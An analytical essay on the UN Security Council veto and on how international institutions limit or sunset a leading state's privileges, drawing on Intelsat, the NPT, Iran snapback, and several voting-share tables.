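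Uniting for Peace has already been adopted, and no permanent member can stop others from using it. The Assembly can use it to record who opposes a war and to preserve evidence or claims for later, but can't use it to oblige a state to stop fighting or to order others to impose sanctions.

### The duty to abstain

The Charter already limits the veto by requiring a party to a dispute to abstain from some votes. Article 27(3) applies this duty to decisions under Chapter VI (peaceful settlement) and Article 52(3) (settlement through regional bodies), but not to enforcement decisions under Chapter VII.

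India, Britain and Egypt account for all the recorded abstentions under the rule in the UN's first years. One scholar counted 16 breaches between 1952 and 1990. Argentina cited the rule in 1960, when it did not vote on its complaint that the Nazi fugitive Adolf Eichmann had been taken from its territory to Israel. Britain stayed out of a 1980 vote on its colony Southern Rhodesia, but did not cite the rule as its reason.

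Russia's conduct towards Ukraine revived the question of whether a permanent member should abstain from votes on its own disputes. In March 2014 Russia vetoed a draft resolution rejecting the referendum it was organising in Crimea, and no Council member objected that it should have abstained. Security Council Report suggests that the other permanent members may have feared losing their own votes in future disputes. More states have raised the objection since 2022, and in September 2024 world leaders promised to apply Article 27 in full.

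If the rule had made Russia abstain, the 2014 draft would have passed, and so would the two drafts on Ukraine that it vetoed in 2022. Russia could have replied that the drafts did not fall under Chapter VI. Council resolutions usually name Chapter VII when they rely on it but hardly ever name Chapter VI, so one suggestion is that drafters start naming it.

The other uncertainty is who counts as a party to a dispute. Security Council Report's *In Hindsight* (2026) describes a draft Assembly resolution on this question that Liechtenstein and 13 other states circulated in March 2026. Under the draft, a state would be a party if it had threatened or used force in violation of the Charter, or if it and another state claimed the same territory. The second test is easier to apply. Russia, for example, says its war is lawful self-defence, but it openly claims Ukrainian regions as its own.

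Neither test would clearly cover a permanent member that protects an ally. Mexico, which supports the draft, would also include any state that gives substantial military support to one side in a conflict on the Council's agenda. This could have required the United States to abstain on some draft resolutions on Gaza, and Russia on some on Syria. This broader test would also make the permanent members much more hostile to the resolution.

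The Assembly could probably adopt Liechtenstein's draft without their support. The Nordic and Benelux countries welcomed it in April, and the African states called for consistent use of the rule but did not endorse the text. Liechtenstein was still promoting the initiative in June and told the Council in July that a party to a dispute should not appear to judge its own case.

Even after adoption, the Council itself would decide whose votes to count. Under its rules of procedure, a president's ruling on a point of order stands unless the Council overrules it. A president could therefore try to exclude a party's vote, much as earlier presidents used such rulings against the double veto. But the presidency changes every month, so a permanent member that tried this against a rival could expect the same treatment later.

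Some lawyers argue that international law already forbids vetoes that block action against atrocities. One of them, Jennifer Trahan, suggests that the Assembly ask the International Court of Justice for an opinion on the question, and Slovenia's president supported such a request in September 2025. The permanent members could not veto the request, but the opinion would not bind them. Sceptics doubt that the Court would find a legal duty to refrain from such vetoes, because governments worded their 2005 declaration on protecting civilians to avoid creating one.

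### Weakening the veto by amendment

Abolishing the veto has wide support but almost no chance of being adopted. The Caribbean states and the L.69 group of developing countries favour it, but both acknowledge that the permanent members will not agree. The United Nations' *Revised Co-Chairs' Elements Paper on Convergences and Divergences* lists some weaker options. The General Assembly could overrule a veto by a large majority, the veto could apply only to enforcement, or a draft resolution could fail only if more than one permanent member opposed it.

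An override rule requiring two-thirds of all General Assembly members would, on paper, have defeated Russia's veto on Ukraine. That threshold is 129 votes, and in March 2022 the Assembly deplored the invasion by 141 votes to 5. Russia could still have ignored the resulting Council resolution.

If blocking a draft had required two vetoes, at least 27 of the 37 drafts vetoed between 2015 and 2024 would have passed, had the votes been the same. Permanent members cast 47 vetoes on those drafts, so at most ten can have had two or more. But governments would change how they vote under such a rule. China could vote no alongside Russia where it has so far abstained. The United States would have more trouble finding a second veto, because its most likely partners, Britain and France, have avoided using theirs for decades. It would probably lose the most from the change, and the amendment would need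 its ratification.

### Giving the veto to more states

African governments oppose the veto in principle but say that while it exists, new African permanent members must have it too. They want at least two permanent seats and argue that without the veto, these would be permanent in name only. They also reject any transitional arrangement that would postpone the question. In September 2024 the Biden administration supported two permanent seats for Africa, but without a veto.

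Brazil, Germany, India and Japan, known as the Group of Four, want permanent seats and have made a more flexible offer. New permanent members would in principle have the same rights as existing ones, but would not use the veto until a review 15 years after the reform had decided whether they could. This review clause favours the existing holders, because the newcomers would still be unable to use the veto if the review ended without a decision. If the decision needed another Charter amendment, any of the original five could block it.

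India has endorsed the offer but takes a harder line itself. In October 2026 it said that every permanent member of a reformed Council must have the veto for as long as the veto exists, according to Webindia123's *Veto should not be an instrument of narrow political expediency* (2026).

Uniting for Consensus, a group led by Italy that includes Pakistan, Mexico and South Korea, opposes any new permanent seats and would add elected ones, most with longer terms. Dawn's *‘Privilege for none’* (2026) reports Pakistan's argument that a veto becomes more embarrassing when more states have voted for a draft. Pakistan gave the example of a 26-member Council in which a decision needed 16 votes, or perhaps 17 or 18.

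The next table compares that Council with one of the same size and threshold in which six new permanent members also have vetoes. The first two rows use the Shapley–Shubik index. The last row assumes that each veto holder independently lets through nine out of ten drafts.

| | Today's Council | 26 members, 5 vetoes | 26 members, 11 vetoes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Share of power of each veto holder | 19.6% | 19.1% | 9.1% |
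| Share of power of all elected members together | 1.9% | 4.6% | 0.02% |
| Chance that nobody vetoes a draft | 59% | 59% | 31% |

Pakistan's plan would make it harder for the permanent members to pass what they want, since they would need 11 other votes instead of four. But it would barely reduce their power to block. Even a threshold of 18 would leave each with 18.1% of the power. Pakistan also suggested that every Council member from a region should have to agree to a resolution about it, which would in effect create more vetoes.

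Extending the veto to six more states would make the Council less able to act, unless the new members rarely used it. Germany points to Britain and France as evidence that permanent members need not use it regularly. African states, however, argue from fairness, which does not depend on whether the Council would pass more resolutions. None of the plans for new seats would have stopped the vetoes over Syria, Ukraine or Gaza.

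### The 2026 negotiations

UN members have negotiated over Council reform every year since 2009. In March 2026, AlBanai (2026), one of the two chairs, said in *Recent developments and current state of the Inter-Governmental Negotiation* that no single model had enough support. He described a possible compromise in which the Assembly would elect states to six or seven new regional seats for long, renewable terms. These states would have the veto while they served, and members would review the system periodically. This would avoid naming new countries in the Charter but more than double the number of states with a veto.

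African governments submitted their own detailed model on 7 April, and members debated the veto a week later. France accepted that candidates for permanent seats could reasonably ask for a veto. Russia called any forced limit unrealistic, and China described the veto as a safety valve. Britain supported a more representative Council but did not say whether new permanent members should have the veto. The chairs circulated a revised summary of positions in June, and on 28 July the Assembly carried the talks over to its next session.

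India said that a few countries were holding Security Council reform "hostage" (IANS, *India decries UNSC reform held hostage by small group*, 2026). China welcomed the decision to roll over the intergovernmental negotiations and asked members to keep to the principle of consensus (Xinhua, *China welcomes rollover of intergovernmental negotiations on Security Council reform*, 2026). In late September the Russian newspaper Izvestia reported that the first agreements were expected by the end of the year, with meetings planned for December. A month later India told the Assembly that 17 rounds of talks had produced no outcome.

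India says the insistence on consensus is holding up UN Security Council reform and calls it a "disguised, de facto veto" (IANS, *India decries 'disguised, de facto veto' preventing UNSC reform advancing*, 2026). The Uniting for Consensus group has used procedural objections to keep the reform talks from adopting a negotiating text. India points out that the 2008 decision behind the talks calls for the "widest possible political acceptance", a lower standard than consensus.

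Opponents need 65 states to defeat an amendment in the Assembly. Uniting for Consensus has only about a dozen core members, but there are 54 African states, and without them an amendment would need 129 of the other 139 members. A plan that denied Africa the veto would therefore have great difficulty passing the Assembly, but all five permanent members would still have to ratify one that granted it.

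## Putting an end date on a privilege

The UN Charter set no end date for the permanent members' vetoes. Founders can instead agree on an end date for a privilege at the start, while the leading state still wants others to join. But some arrangements that look temporary can last indefinitely if the members later disagree.

### Five devices

| Device | How it works | Who controls renewal | If nobody agrees |
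| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed expiry | The privilege ends on a set date | Any group able to block a vote to renew it | It ends |
| Falling cap | A limit on the leader's voting share drops on a schedule | Any group able to block a change to the schedule | The limit keeps dropping |
| Interim agreement | Members promise to negotiate a permanent agreement | The states whose consent the new agreement needs | The interim terms continue, unless they also have an expiry date |
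| Review clause | Members promise to reconsider the privilege | Any group able to block a change, often the holder alone | It continues |
| Reversed default | After a complaint, the privilege ends unless members vote to keep it | Any group able to block that vote | It ends |

Suppose a leader has 40% of the votes and the right to appoint the institution's head. If a review clause requires 75% of the votes to remove this right, the other members can never remove it on their own, because they have only 60%. If the right instead expires after ten years and renewing it takes 75%, the leader needs another 35% from other members, and members with just over 25% can end the right by not voting to renew it.

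An expiry date protects the other members only if the threshold for renewal is high enough. If renewal takes only a simple majority, the leader needs just over 10 percentage points of the vote from the others, and may get them from a few close allies. The EU's old voting weights ended on schedule in 2017, and keeping them would have required every member's agreement. China's forecasts that its veto at the AIIB would fade were not backed by a comparable rule.

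### Intelsat's interim terms

Intelsat, which owned and ran a global system of communications satellites, began in 1964 with an interim agreement. Members received votes in proportion to their quotas, the shares of the cost they agreed to pay. The Communications Satellite Corporation (Comsat), a private company that the US Congress had authorised in 1962, held the American quota and managed the system.

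Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) puts the opening American share of Intelsat's votes at 60.1% and its minimum at 50.5%. These figures are inconsistent, because new members could take at most 17% of the votes, with everyone else's share shrinking in proportion, and 83% of 60.1% is 49.9%. The treaty's annex, printed in the UK Foreign Office's *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966), gives the American share as 61.0%. With this figure, the nineteen founding quotas add up to exactly 100% and the minimum is 50.6%.

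| | Share at signing | Share if newcomers took the full 17% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| United States | 61.0% | 50.6% |
| Fifteen European states | 30.5% | 25.3% |
| Canada, Australia and Japan | 8.5% | 7.1% |
| Newcomers | 0% | 17.0% |

When the governing committee could not agree unanimously, the United States could decide ordinary matters alone, but the fourteen key decisions needed its votes plus another 12.5 points. At signing, at least 4 of those points had to come from Europe, even if Canada, Australia and Japan all supported the United States.

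For some decisions, the requirement fell from 12.5 to 8.5 points after 60 days. The lower figure was equal to the combined votes of Canada, Australia and Japan, so Europe could delay such a decision but not stop it if those three supported the United States. The lower figure applied only to the first satellites and to the basic global coverage planned for 1967. Later improvements to the system always needed 12.5 points.

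New members would have weakened Europe's position as well as the American one. With 17% of the votes, the new members could have supplied the 12.5 points without European help. Forethought notes that Washington expected developing countries to accept its terms easily. The fall from 61% to 50.6% therefore overstates how much influence the United States gave up by letting newcomers dilute the founders' shares.

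### A promise to renegotiate

Article IX of the interim agreement required the committee to report on permanent arrangements by January 1969. The United States then had to call a conference within three months, and the members were to aim to have a new agreement in force by January 1970. Article IX also required the permanent organisation to be open to every member of the International Telecommunication Union, protect existing investments and give all its members a chance to help determine general policy.

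None of this guaranteed an end to American control. Under Article XV, the interim agreement stayed in force until a permanent one replaced it, so a deadlock would have left the United States with its majority. There was no penalty for missing the target date of 1970.

The United States accepted the promise because it wanted a system quickly and expected its advantage to shrink. The State Department's *Position Paper for the United States Delegation* (1964) put an early start first among its objectives and said that American bargaining power might be "at its peak during the early years", when the United States had a monopoly of the necessary rockets and technology. European governments mainly wanted assurance that this monopoly would not last, and the paper suggested that they might demand that assurance in return for letting Comsat manage the interim system.

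The Europeans strengthened their position by negotiating together. In March 1964, *Memorandum From the Legal Adviser (Chayes) to the Under Secretary of State* reported that Comsat preferred to deal with governments one by one but might have to accept that this was impossible. The Europeans had just rejected a proposal for bilateral talks. They could not launch a competing system for years, but Washington needed other countries to build or permit ground stations and wanted allies to invest.

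Early control was valuable partly because the first decisions would be hard to reverse. The American telephone company AT&T had been developing medium-altitude satellites, which needed expensive ground stations and suited the busy routes between rich countries. The US government wanted satellites that stayed above one point on the equator because poorer countries could use them with simpler equipment. The government got its choice while it still had a majority, and Intelsat reached global coverage in 1969.

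At Intelsat, the United States took most of the control early and agreed to negotiate over it later. This was almost the reverse of the bargain Ikenberry described, in which a leader limits itself early to keep some influence later. In June 1964, according to Tubby's *Telegram From the Embassy in Switzerland to the Department of State*, American officials told the Soviet Union that the country that had pioneered the technology should have the main influence in the organisation's early years. The Soviet delegates questioned why telephone traffic should give the United States a majority.

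### From 61% to 40%

The United States made its opening offer for the permanent agreement in October 1967, more than a year before the committee's report was due. The offer, reproduced in the U.S. government's *Intelsat Documents and Position Papers*, would have given up the American majority but kept a veto. The final agreement, which the United Nations (1981) published in its treaty series, went further.

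| | Interim agreement, 1964 | American offer, 1967 | Final agreement, 1971 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Basis of votes | Expected telephone traffic | Use of the satellites, updated yearly | Use of the satellites, updated regularly |
| Limit on one member's votes | None | 50% | 40% |
| Threshold for substantive decisions | Majority, with extra votes for 14 matters | Two-thirds of votes | Two-thirds of votes from at least four governors, or all governors but three |
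| Could a member at the limit block alone? | Yes, the United States could | Yes | No |

Each governor on the board represented a large investor or a group of smaller ones. With 40% of the votes, the United States could stop the others from reaching two-thirds. But a decision also passed if all but three governors supported it, regardless of their voting shares. On a board of 21, any 18 governors could therefore overrule the United States, so it needed three others to block a decision. At the IMF, the United States can use its veto alone.

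Votes above the 40% limit went to the other governors in equal parts. If the United States had been entitled to 52% on a board of 21, each of the other twenty would have gained 0.6 points. A governor with 1.5% would have risen to 2.1%, a much larger proportional gain than a governor with 10% would have received.

Regular updates to each country's share eventually mattered more than the cap. As other countries' traffic grew, the American share fell to roughly a quarter by the early 1980s, too little for the United States to block a two-thirds vote alone. These reductions didn't each require a new negotiation, as increases in China's share do at the IMF.

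Management was a separate dispute. The 1967 offer kept Comsat as the single manager, with more staff from other countries. Replacing Comsat would have required the support of members with two-thirds of the investment, so the United States could have blocked this as long as its share stayed above one-third. An American negotiator told the COMSAT History Project that most of the 69 or so members wanted an international organisation instead of one dominated by the United States, and that Comsat's role was a central question.

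The final agreement gave Comsat a contract with an end date and set deadlines for preparing its successor. The deadlines ran from February 1973, when the agreement took effect.

| Deadline | Step |
| --- | --- |
| End of 1976 | A director general takes office and begins supervising Comsat |
| February 1977 | The board recommends a permanent management structure |
| February 1978 | The Assembly of Parties, with one vote per country, adopts a structure |
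| February 1979 | Comsat's contract ends |

Comsat's term as manager had a fixed expiry. The treaty set the length of its contract, so extending the contract would have required amending the treaty. Members had also appointed a successor and given that person time to learn the work. Comsat's term ended in 1979.

The interim voting terms had no such deadline, and the United States could have prolonged them by refusing every draft. Negotiators agreed on a text only after three conferences between 1969 and 1971 and a compromise proposed by Japan and Australia. The new agreement came into force three years after the target, and the United States kept its majority in the meantime.

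Washington may have given way partly because its technological lead was shrinking, other countries wanted regional satellite systems, and any member could leave on three months' notice. Levy (1975), in *INTELSAT*, attributed the outcome to politics as well as technology, and the dates support this view. Europe did not have its own working launcher until 1979, and the Soviet-led alternative, Intersputnik, remained small, so the United States could probably have held out longer. It cared more about keeping its allies in one global system than about keeping a majority, and the promised conference gave those allies an occasion to demand changes. A leader that valued its majority more could have kept it under the same clause.

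The other members also improved their alternatives to Intelsat. The final agreement required a state planning a separate international satellite system to consult Intelsat about interference and economic harm. Intelsat could only make recommendations in response, so it could not forbid a regional competitor.

### The Non-Proliferation Treaty's 25 years

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) took effect in March 1970. It lets the five states that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967 keep their weapons, although they must negotiate towards disarmament in good faith. All other parties promise not to acquire any. The same five states have vetoes in the Security Council.

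The United States and the Soviet Union originally wanted the treaty to have no end date. Italy and West Germany were among the states reluctant to renounce nuclear weapons permanently while others kept them. The negotiators settled on 25 years, after which a conference would decide whether to extend the treaty indefinitely or for one or more fixed periods.

A majority of the parties would decide how to extend the NPT. None of the five nuclear states could block that choice, although each can block an amendment to the treaty. By 1995 the treaty had 178 parties, so 90 votes would be enough, and the states without nuclear weapons could have insisted on a short extension. The treaty did not list immediate termination as an option or specify what would happen if no option won a majority.

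The conference extended the treaty indefinitely on 11 May 1995, without a vote. More than 100 states had already sponsored a Canadian proposal to do so. Indonesia and about ten others had proposed extending it for rolling 25-year periods, which would have kept a regular chance to press the nuclear states. In return for giving up that chance, the non-nuclear states got a stronger system of reviews, a list of disarmament aims and a resolution calling for a Middle East free of nuclear and other weapons of mass destruction.

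Failing to keep these promises had no automatic consequence. One aim was a treaty banning nuclear tests, which governments completed in 1996 but which has still not entered into force. Another was a weapons-free zone in the Middle East, which does not exist. Review conferences in 2005, 2015 and 2022 ended without an agreed final document, but the Non-Proliferation Treaty remained in force.

Critics of the 1995 decision argue that non-nuclear states gave up their best means of pressing for disarmament. Its defenders reply that neighbours who expect a treaty to expire may start preparing their own weapons. On expiry, the defenders have the stronger argument. A lapse would have freed every non-nuclear state from its promise while leaving the five nuclear powers with their arsenals, so threatening to let the treaty lapse would have hurt the states making the threat. Rolling extensions might have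 preserved some pressure at less risk, but only if governments believed that a majority would one day refuse to renew.

### The Charter's missing conference

Small states at the UN's founding conference in San Francisco wanted a chance to reconsider the veto, and Article 109 of the Charter provided for a conference to review the whole document. If no such conference had met before the General Assembly's tenth annual session, in 1955, a proposal to call one would automatically go on that session's agenda. Calling it would then take a majority of the Assembly and any seven members of the Security Council, so no single permanent member could veto it.

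In November 1955 the Assembly decided to hold a conference "at an appropriate time", and the Security Council agreed the next month by nine votes to one, with the Soviet Union against and France abstaining. But neither body set a date. The Assembly appointed a committee to recommend one, and that committee met on and off until 1967 without doing so.

Even a successful conference could not have removed the veto by itself, because its recommendations would have needed the same ratifications as any other Charter amendment. States that wanted reform could force a discussion, but the veto's holders controlled the result. Many governments in 1955 also wanted to wait because they feared that reopening the Charter during the Cold War would make the Charter worse.

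Article 109 and Intelsat's Article IX both provided for a future conference and left the old rules in force if it failed. But Intelsat's leader had accepted in advance that the rules would change, named a target date and had to call the conference itself, whereas under Article 109 the permanent members had promised only to let others raise the question.

### How snapback got around the veto

An end date on Security Council sanctions shifts the need for a new vote from the states that want to lift them to the states that want to keep them. When the Council imposed sanctions on Iraq in 1990, it set no end date. Lifting them required a new resolution, which the United States or Britain could veto, and most of the sanctions lasted until after the invasion of 2003. From 2000 the Council began to put time limits on some sanctions, starting with a 12-month arms embargo on Eritrea and Ethiopia. A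 time limit lets any permanent member end a measure by vetoing its renewal. In March 2024 Russia vetoed an extension for the experts who monitored sanctions on North Korea, and their mandate expired a month later. The sanctions themselves had no end date and remained in force.

Negotiators of the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran needed a way to suspend UN sanctions without letting Russia or China block their return. Resolution 2231, which the Security Council adopted unanimously that July, did this through a procedure called *snapback*.

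1. A state taking part in the deal notifies the Council that it believes another participant is seriously breaking its commitments.
2. A Council member submits a draft resolution to continue the sanctions relief. If nobody does so within ten days, the Council's president must.
3. The Council votes within 30 days of the notification.
4. Unless the Council adopts the draft, the old sanctions return when the 30 days are over.

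A veto normally prevents the Council from imposing sanctions. Under snapback, sanctions on Iran would return unless the Council passed a resolution to stop them, which the United States, Britain or France could veto. Russia and China could not use their own vetoes to block the sanctions. They accepted this in 2015 as part of a deal they wanted, and the power to use snapback would expire on 18 October 2025.

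The first attempt to use it failed because Council members disputed whether the United States was entitled to start the process. President Trump had taken the United States out of the deal in 2018, but in August 2020 his administration claimed that Resolution 2231 still named the country as a participant. Thirteen of the Council's fifteen members disagreed, and the Council's president declined to act. The Biden administration withdrew the American claim in February 2021.

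Britain, France and Germany, which had stayed in the deal, began the process on 28 August 2025. Iran had been enriching uranium to 60%, above the deal's limit of 3.67%. The three governments offered to delay the sanctions if Iran restored access for inspectors, accounted for its enriched uranium and resumed talks with the United States, but they and Iran reached no agreement.

On 19 September a draft to continue the relief received four votes in favour and nine against, with two abstentions. A week later Russia and China proposed a six-month delay, which failed by the same margin. Both drafts fell five votes short of the nine they needed, so the three Western permanent members did not need their vetoes. The sanctions returned at the end of 27 September, New York time.

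Russia and China refused to recognise this result. They argued that the Europeans had broken their own commitments under the deal, including by keeping sanctions they should have lifted in 2023, and had not properly completed the deal's dispute procedure. The Europeans replied that they had begun that procedure in January 2020 and that Iran's breaches were extensive. On 18 October, Iran, Russia and China declared that Resolution 2231 and all its restrictions had expired.

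The objection about procedure has some basis, since the deal provided steps for resolving disputes first. But Resolution 2231 made snapback depend on a participant's notification, and did not give Russia or China the power to reject one. Under the text of the resolution, the sanctions are back in force. Russia and China can still decline to apply them and can veto new measures to support them. In September 2026 they vetoed the draft on the panel of experts.

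The expiry date also affected when the Europeans acted. If they had waited until late September to begin, the 30-day period would have run past 18 October and they would have lost the power permanently. States have a reason to use a right that is about to expire, even when more time might produce a settlement.

### Why some end dates hold

A sunset clause is easiest to carry out when members can end the privilege and keep everything else. Comsat could stop managing Intelsat without shutting down the satellites, and the EU could replace its voting weights and still pass laws. The NPT, however, tied the position of the nuclear states to promises that protected everyone else. By 1995, most non-nuclear states preferred an unequal treaty to the risk of having none. A designer who wants a leader's extra votes to end should therefore set an expiry date for those votes but not for the institution.

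It also helps if the institution can carry out the change itself. When a member's votes expire, staff can stop counting them, but sanctions work only if governments apply them at their ports and banks. Snapback could therefore restore the sanctions in law but not make Russia and China observe them. Losing votes would not restrain a leading state willing to ignore the institution or leave it, but the other members could continue under the new rule.

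Whether a privilege ends on schedule also depends on how its holder's position changes before the deadline. By 1973 the United States had already chosen Intelsat's satellites and achieved global coverage, so it had less to lose from giving up its majority. If a leader instead becomes stronger, it may demand an extension and threaten to leave if it does not get one. The other members have the legal right to refuse, but they may vote for renewal anyway if they have no good alternative to keeping the leader in.

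## Which designs rivals have accepted and refused

The Soviet Union joined the United Nations in 1945 with a veto, and a year later it refused an American plan to suspend the veto on atomic energy matters. These decisions suggest that a rival will join a dominant state's institution, even on unequal terms, if it can block action against itself. Later cases fit this idea less well.

### What the Soviet Union turned down

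In June 1946 Bernard Baruch, the American delegate to the UN's new Atomic Energy Commission, proposed an international authority that would own or manage all dangerous atomic activities, from uranium mines to reactors. The United States, then the only state with atomic bombs, would dispose of them once the system was working. The Security Council would punish violators, and on this subject alone there would be "no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements".

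All five permanent members would have lost the veto, but the Soviet Union would have risked more than the United States. The early Council had a Western majority, so it was far more likely to act against Moscow than against Washington.

The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed a treaty that would ban atomic weapons and require states to destroy existing ones within three months, but he rejected any change to the veto. In March 1947 he told the Council that the Soviet people could not count on the goodwill of the authority's majority, and that his government would not let such a body decide the fate of its economy. Moscow conceded that inspectors could do routine work without a veto, but wanted the Council to keep control over punishment. The Commission backed the American approach by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The Soviet Union vetoed it in the Council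 in June 1948.

The Baruch Plan would probably have failed even if it had kept the Security Council veto over punishments. The Soviet Union was already building its own bomb, which it tested in 1949, and the plan let the United States keep its weapons until a late stage. Dean Acheson, who had overseen an earlier version without the clause removing the veto, thought the clause added nothing, because punishing a great power would mean war under any voting rule.

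The negotiators at Bretton Woods offered the Soviet Union better terms. Its IMF quota of $1.2 billion was the third largest and would have given it about 12.4% of the votes. It could not have blocked a decision that needed 80% of the votes on its own, but its 13.6% share of the quotas would have given it the written veto over a uniform change in all currencies' values. The negotiators also let a member change its own currency's value without permission if this did not affect other members' international transactions, which suited the Soviet Union because the state controlled all its foreign trade.

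Moscow let the deadline of 31 December 1945 pass. Officially, it needed more time to study the agreements in light of post-war conditions. But in a memorandum that month, the foreign ministry argued that joining might look like weakness because Washington had not offered the reconstruction loan Moscow wanted. In 1947 a Soviet delegate called the Fund and the World Bank "branches of Wall Street". Voting shares do not feature much in these explanations, and the finance officials who studied the terms had favoured joining.

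Intelsat's voting rules were an obstacle to Soviet membership. Under the interim terms, the United States could decide ordinary matters alone, and all later members together could hold at most 17% of the votes. The Soviet Union made few international telephone calls, so a system based on traffic would have given it only a small part of that share. It had its own rockets and, from 1965, its own communications satellites. In 1971 it founded Intersputnik with eight allied states. Each member had one vote, and a member that opposed a decision could exempt itself by written declaration. Russia joined Intelsat long after the United States had lost its majority.

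### The seabed Council

The United States has also refused an institution that others designed. The 1982 Convention on the Law of the Sea created the International Seabed Authority, with a Council of 36 states. Developing countries had the most votes in the negotiations and wrote much of the mining regime. They reserved a Council seat for the largest consumer of the minerals, which in practice meant the United States. The Council could adopt mining rules only by consensus, so any member could block them.

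President Ronald Reagan announced in July 1982 that the United States would not sign the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea. He objected that its decision-making process did not fairly reflect or protect American interests, and that amendments could bind the country without its consent. He was right about the amendments, because a review conference held after fifteen years of commercial mining could have changed the mining rules with the support of three-quarters of the parties. Reagan also opposed production limits and a duty to share technology, so voting rules were only part of the dispute.

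A 1994 agreement met most of these objections. It removed the review conference's power to bind dissenters and reserved a Council seat for the state that had the largest economy on the day the Convention took effect. That state is the United States, and the seat will remain American even if China's economy becomes larger. The agreement also divided the Council into groups called chambers. When consensus is not required, a majority of any chamber can now block a decision on substance, so the United States would need the support of two of the other three members of its chamber to block one. It could block mining rules by itself, because the Council still needs consensus to adopt them. It could also block financial decisions by itself, because the finance committee decides by consensus and has seats reserved for the five largest contributors.

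Stronger blocking rights satisfied American negotiators, and the Clinton administration signed the agreement, but the Senate has never voted on it. Opponents in the Senate object to paying an international body and to limits on American sovereignty. In 2012, 34 senators declared their opposition, enough to defeat a treaty. In April 2025, President Trump ordered officials to speed up seabed mining permits under American law, including for areas that the Authority regulates.

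### One vote among many

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, promotes peaceful uses of atomic energy and checks that states do not divert materials to weapons. Its statute reserves board seats for the members most advanced in atomic technology. The outgoing board selects these members and the statute does not name them, so the list can change. China gained a reserved seat when it joined in 1984. Each of the board's 35 members has one vote, and most decisions need only a majority.

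The Soviet Union at first insisted that a ban on nuclear weapons come before the creation of an International Atomic Energy Agency. It dropped that condition in 1955 and joined talks on the agency's statute, which 81 states approved unanimously the next year. Soviet negotiators wanted the agency to respect states' sovereignty and to answer to the UN, including the Security Council. The statute gave Moscow no veto on the agency's board, but it allowed inspections only in states that had accepted safeguards and required the agency to refer serious violations to the Council. In June 2025 the board voted 19 to 3 to find Iran in breach of its obligations. Russia and China voted against the finding but could not block it, though they could still veto any new Security Council sanctions.

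The Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan but accepted the IAEA, and the difference in design may not explain why. The IAEA had weaker powers and left punishment to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. By 1956, however, the Soviet Union also had nuclear weapons of its own and much less to fear from inspection.

The New Development Bank, which Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa agreed to create in 2014, goes further towards equality. Each founder subscribed $10 billion and received 20% of the votes, although China's economy was larger than the other four combined. The most important decisions need four of the five founders and two-thirds of all votes, so no founder has a veto. India had pressed for equal shares to keep any one country from dominating the bank. China got the headquarters in Shanghai, and the first president was Indian. The founders' shares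 fall as new members join, but the charter guarantees the five at least 55% of the votes combined.

In March 2022, after the invasion of Ukraine, the bank suspended new lending in Russia, which had no veto to stop it. Russia remained a member.

The Global Environment Facility, which pays for environmental projects in poorer countries, began in 1991 as a World Bank programme. Developing countries wanted a system closer to the UN's equal votes, while donors wanted control over their money. At the 1992 Earth Summit, governments called for a transparent and democratic system that also gave "due weight" to donors' contributions. Under the 1994 settlement, if the Facility's council can't reach consensus, a decision needs a double majority, meaning support from 60% of participating states and from states that provide 60% of contributions.

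Countries can block a decision if they make up more than 40% of the members or supply more than 40% of the contributions. Developing countries are numerous enough to do this, and donors contribute enough money. The United States supplied about a fifth of the first replenishment, so it could not block alone. Neither group has to trust the other's majority, but a single state such as China has to persuade others to join it before it can block.

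### Four equal parts in Asia's currency fund

The Chiang Mai Initiative Multilateralisation is a $240 billion arrangement among China, Japan, South Korea and the ten Southeast Asian states that belonged to ASEAN when the arrangement began. A member short of dollars can swap its own currency for them. The idea grew out of the Asian financial crisis of 1997. Han (2023), in *The CMI and CMIM*, writes that policymakers believed a regional framework could have averted or shortened the crisis and replaced or supplemented the IMF's role.

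China and Japan both wanted to lead the Chiang Mai Initiative Multilateralisation, a currency swap arrangement among the ASEAN countries, China, Japan and South Korea. Its voting formula gives Japan as many votes as China and Hong Kong combined. Each member gets one vote per billion dollars committed, and each of the thirteen countries also gets 3.2 basic votes. Hong Kong contributes separately but gets no basic votes.

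| | Contribution ($ billion) | Basic votes | Total votes | Voting share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| China with Hong Kong | 76.8 | 3.2 | 80.0 | 28.41% |
| Japan | 76.8 | 3.2 | 80.0 | 28.41% |
| ASEAN's ten members | 48.0 | 32.0 | 80.0 | 28.41% |
| South Korea | 38.4 | 3.2 | 41.6 | 14.77% |

If each country gets *b* basic votes, ASEAN has 48 + 10*b* votes and Japan has 76.8 + *b*, so 3.2 is the only value of *b* that gives them equal votes.

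AMRO, the fund's surveillance office, says the 2010 agreement requires a two-thirds majority for lending decisions and consensus on fundamental matters such as the fund's size and each member's contribution. The later amendments listed in the *Chiang Mai Initiative Multilateralization FAQ* (2022) doubled the fund and changed its loan terms but did not alter the lending threshold. Under AMRO's own treaty, the *Agreement Establishing ASEAN+3 Macroeconomic Research Office* (2016), the office's committee seeks consensus first and otherwise needs two-thirds of total votes.

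Suppose ASEAN's members vote together.

| Who votes yes | Voting share | Passes at two-thirds? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| China, Japan and ASEAN | 85.2% | Yes |
| South Korea and any two of the others | 71.6% | Yes |
| Any two of China, Japan and ASEAN | 56.8% | No |
| South Korea and one other | 43.2% | No |

Any three of the four can pass a decision, any two can block one, and none can block alone. Although South Korea has about half as many votes as China, each therefore has a quarter of the voting power on the Banzhaf index.

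This balance depends on ASEAN's unity. China, Japan and South Korea can approve a loan without any ASEAN votes. If ASEAN splits, China can block a loan with the help of one of ASEAN's five larger contributors and any other ASEAN member. Parity also depends on Hong Kong's votes. The surveillance office's treaty requires Hong Kong to vote separately from China, which has 25.43% of the votes without it.

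A state that loses a lending vote may have to pay. If Indonesia borrowed its maximum of $22.76 billion, China and Hong Kong would supply about a third, or $7.6 billion. A member normally needs the others' approval to opt out, but not in exceptional cases, such as when its own laws prevent it from contributing. Central banks keep their reserves until the members approve a swap, so an outvoted government could also refuse to transfer the money.

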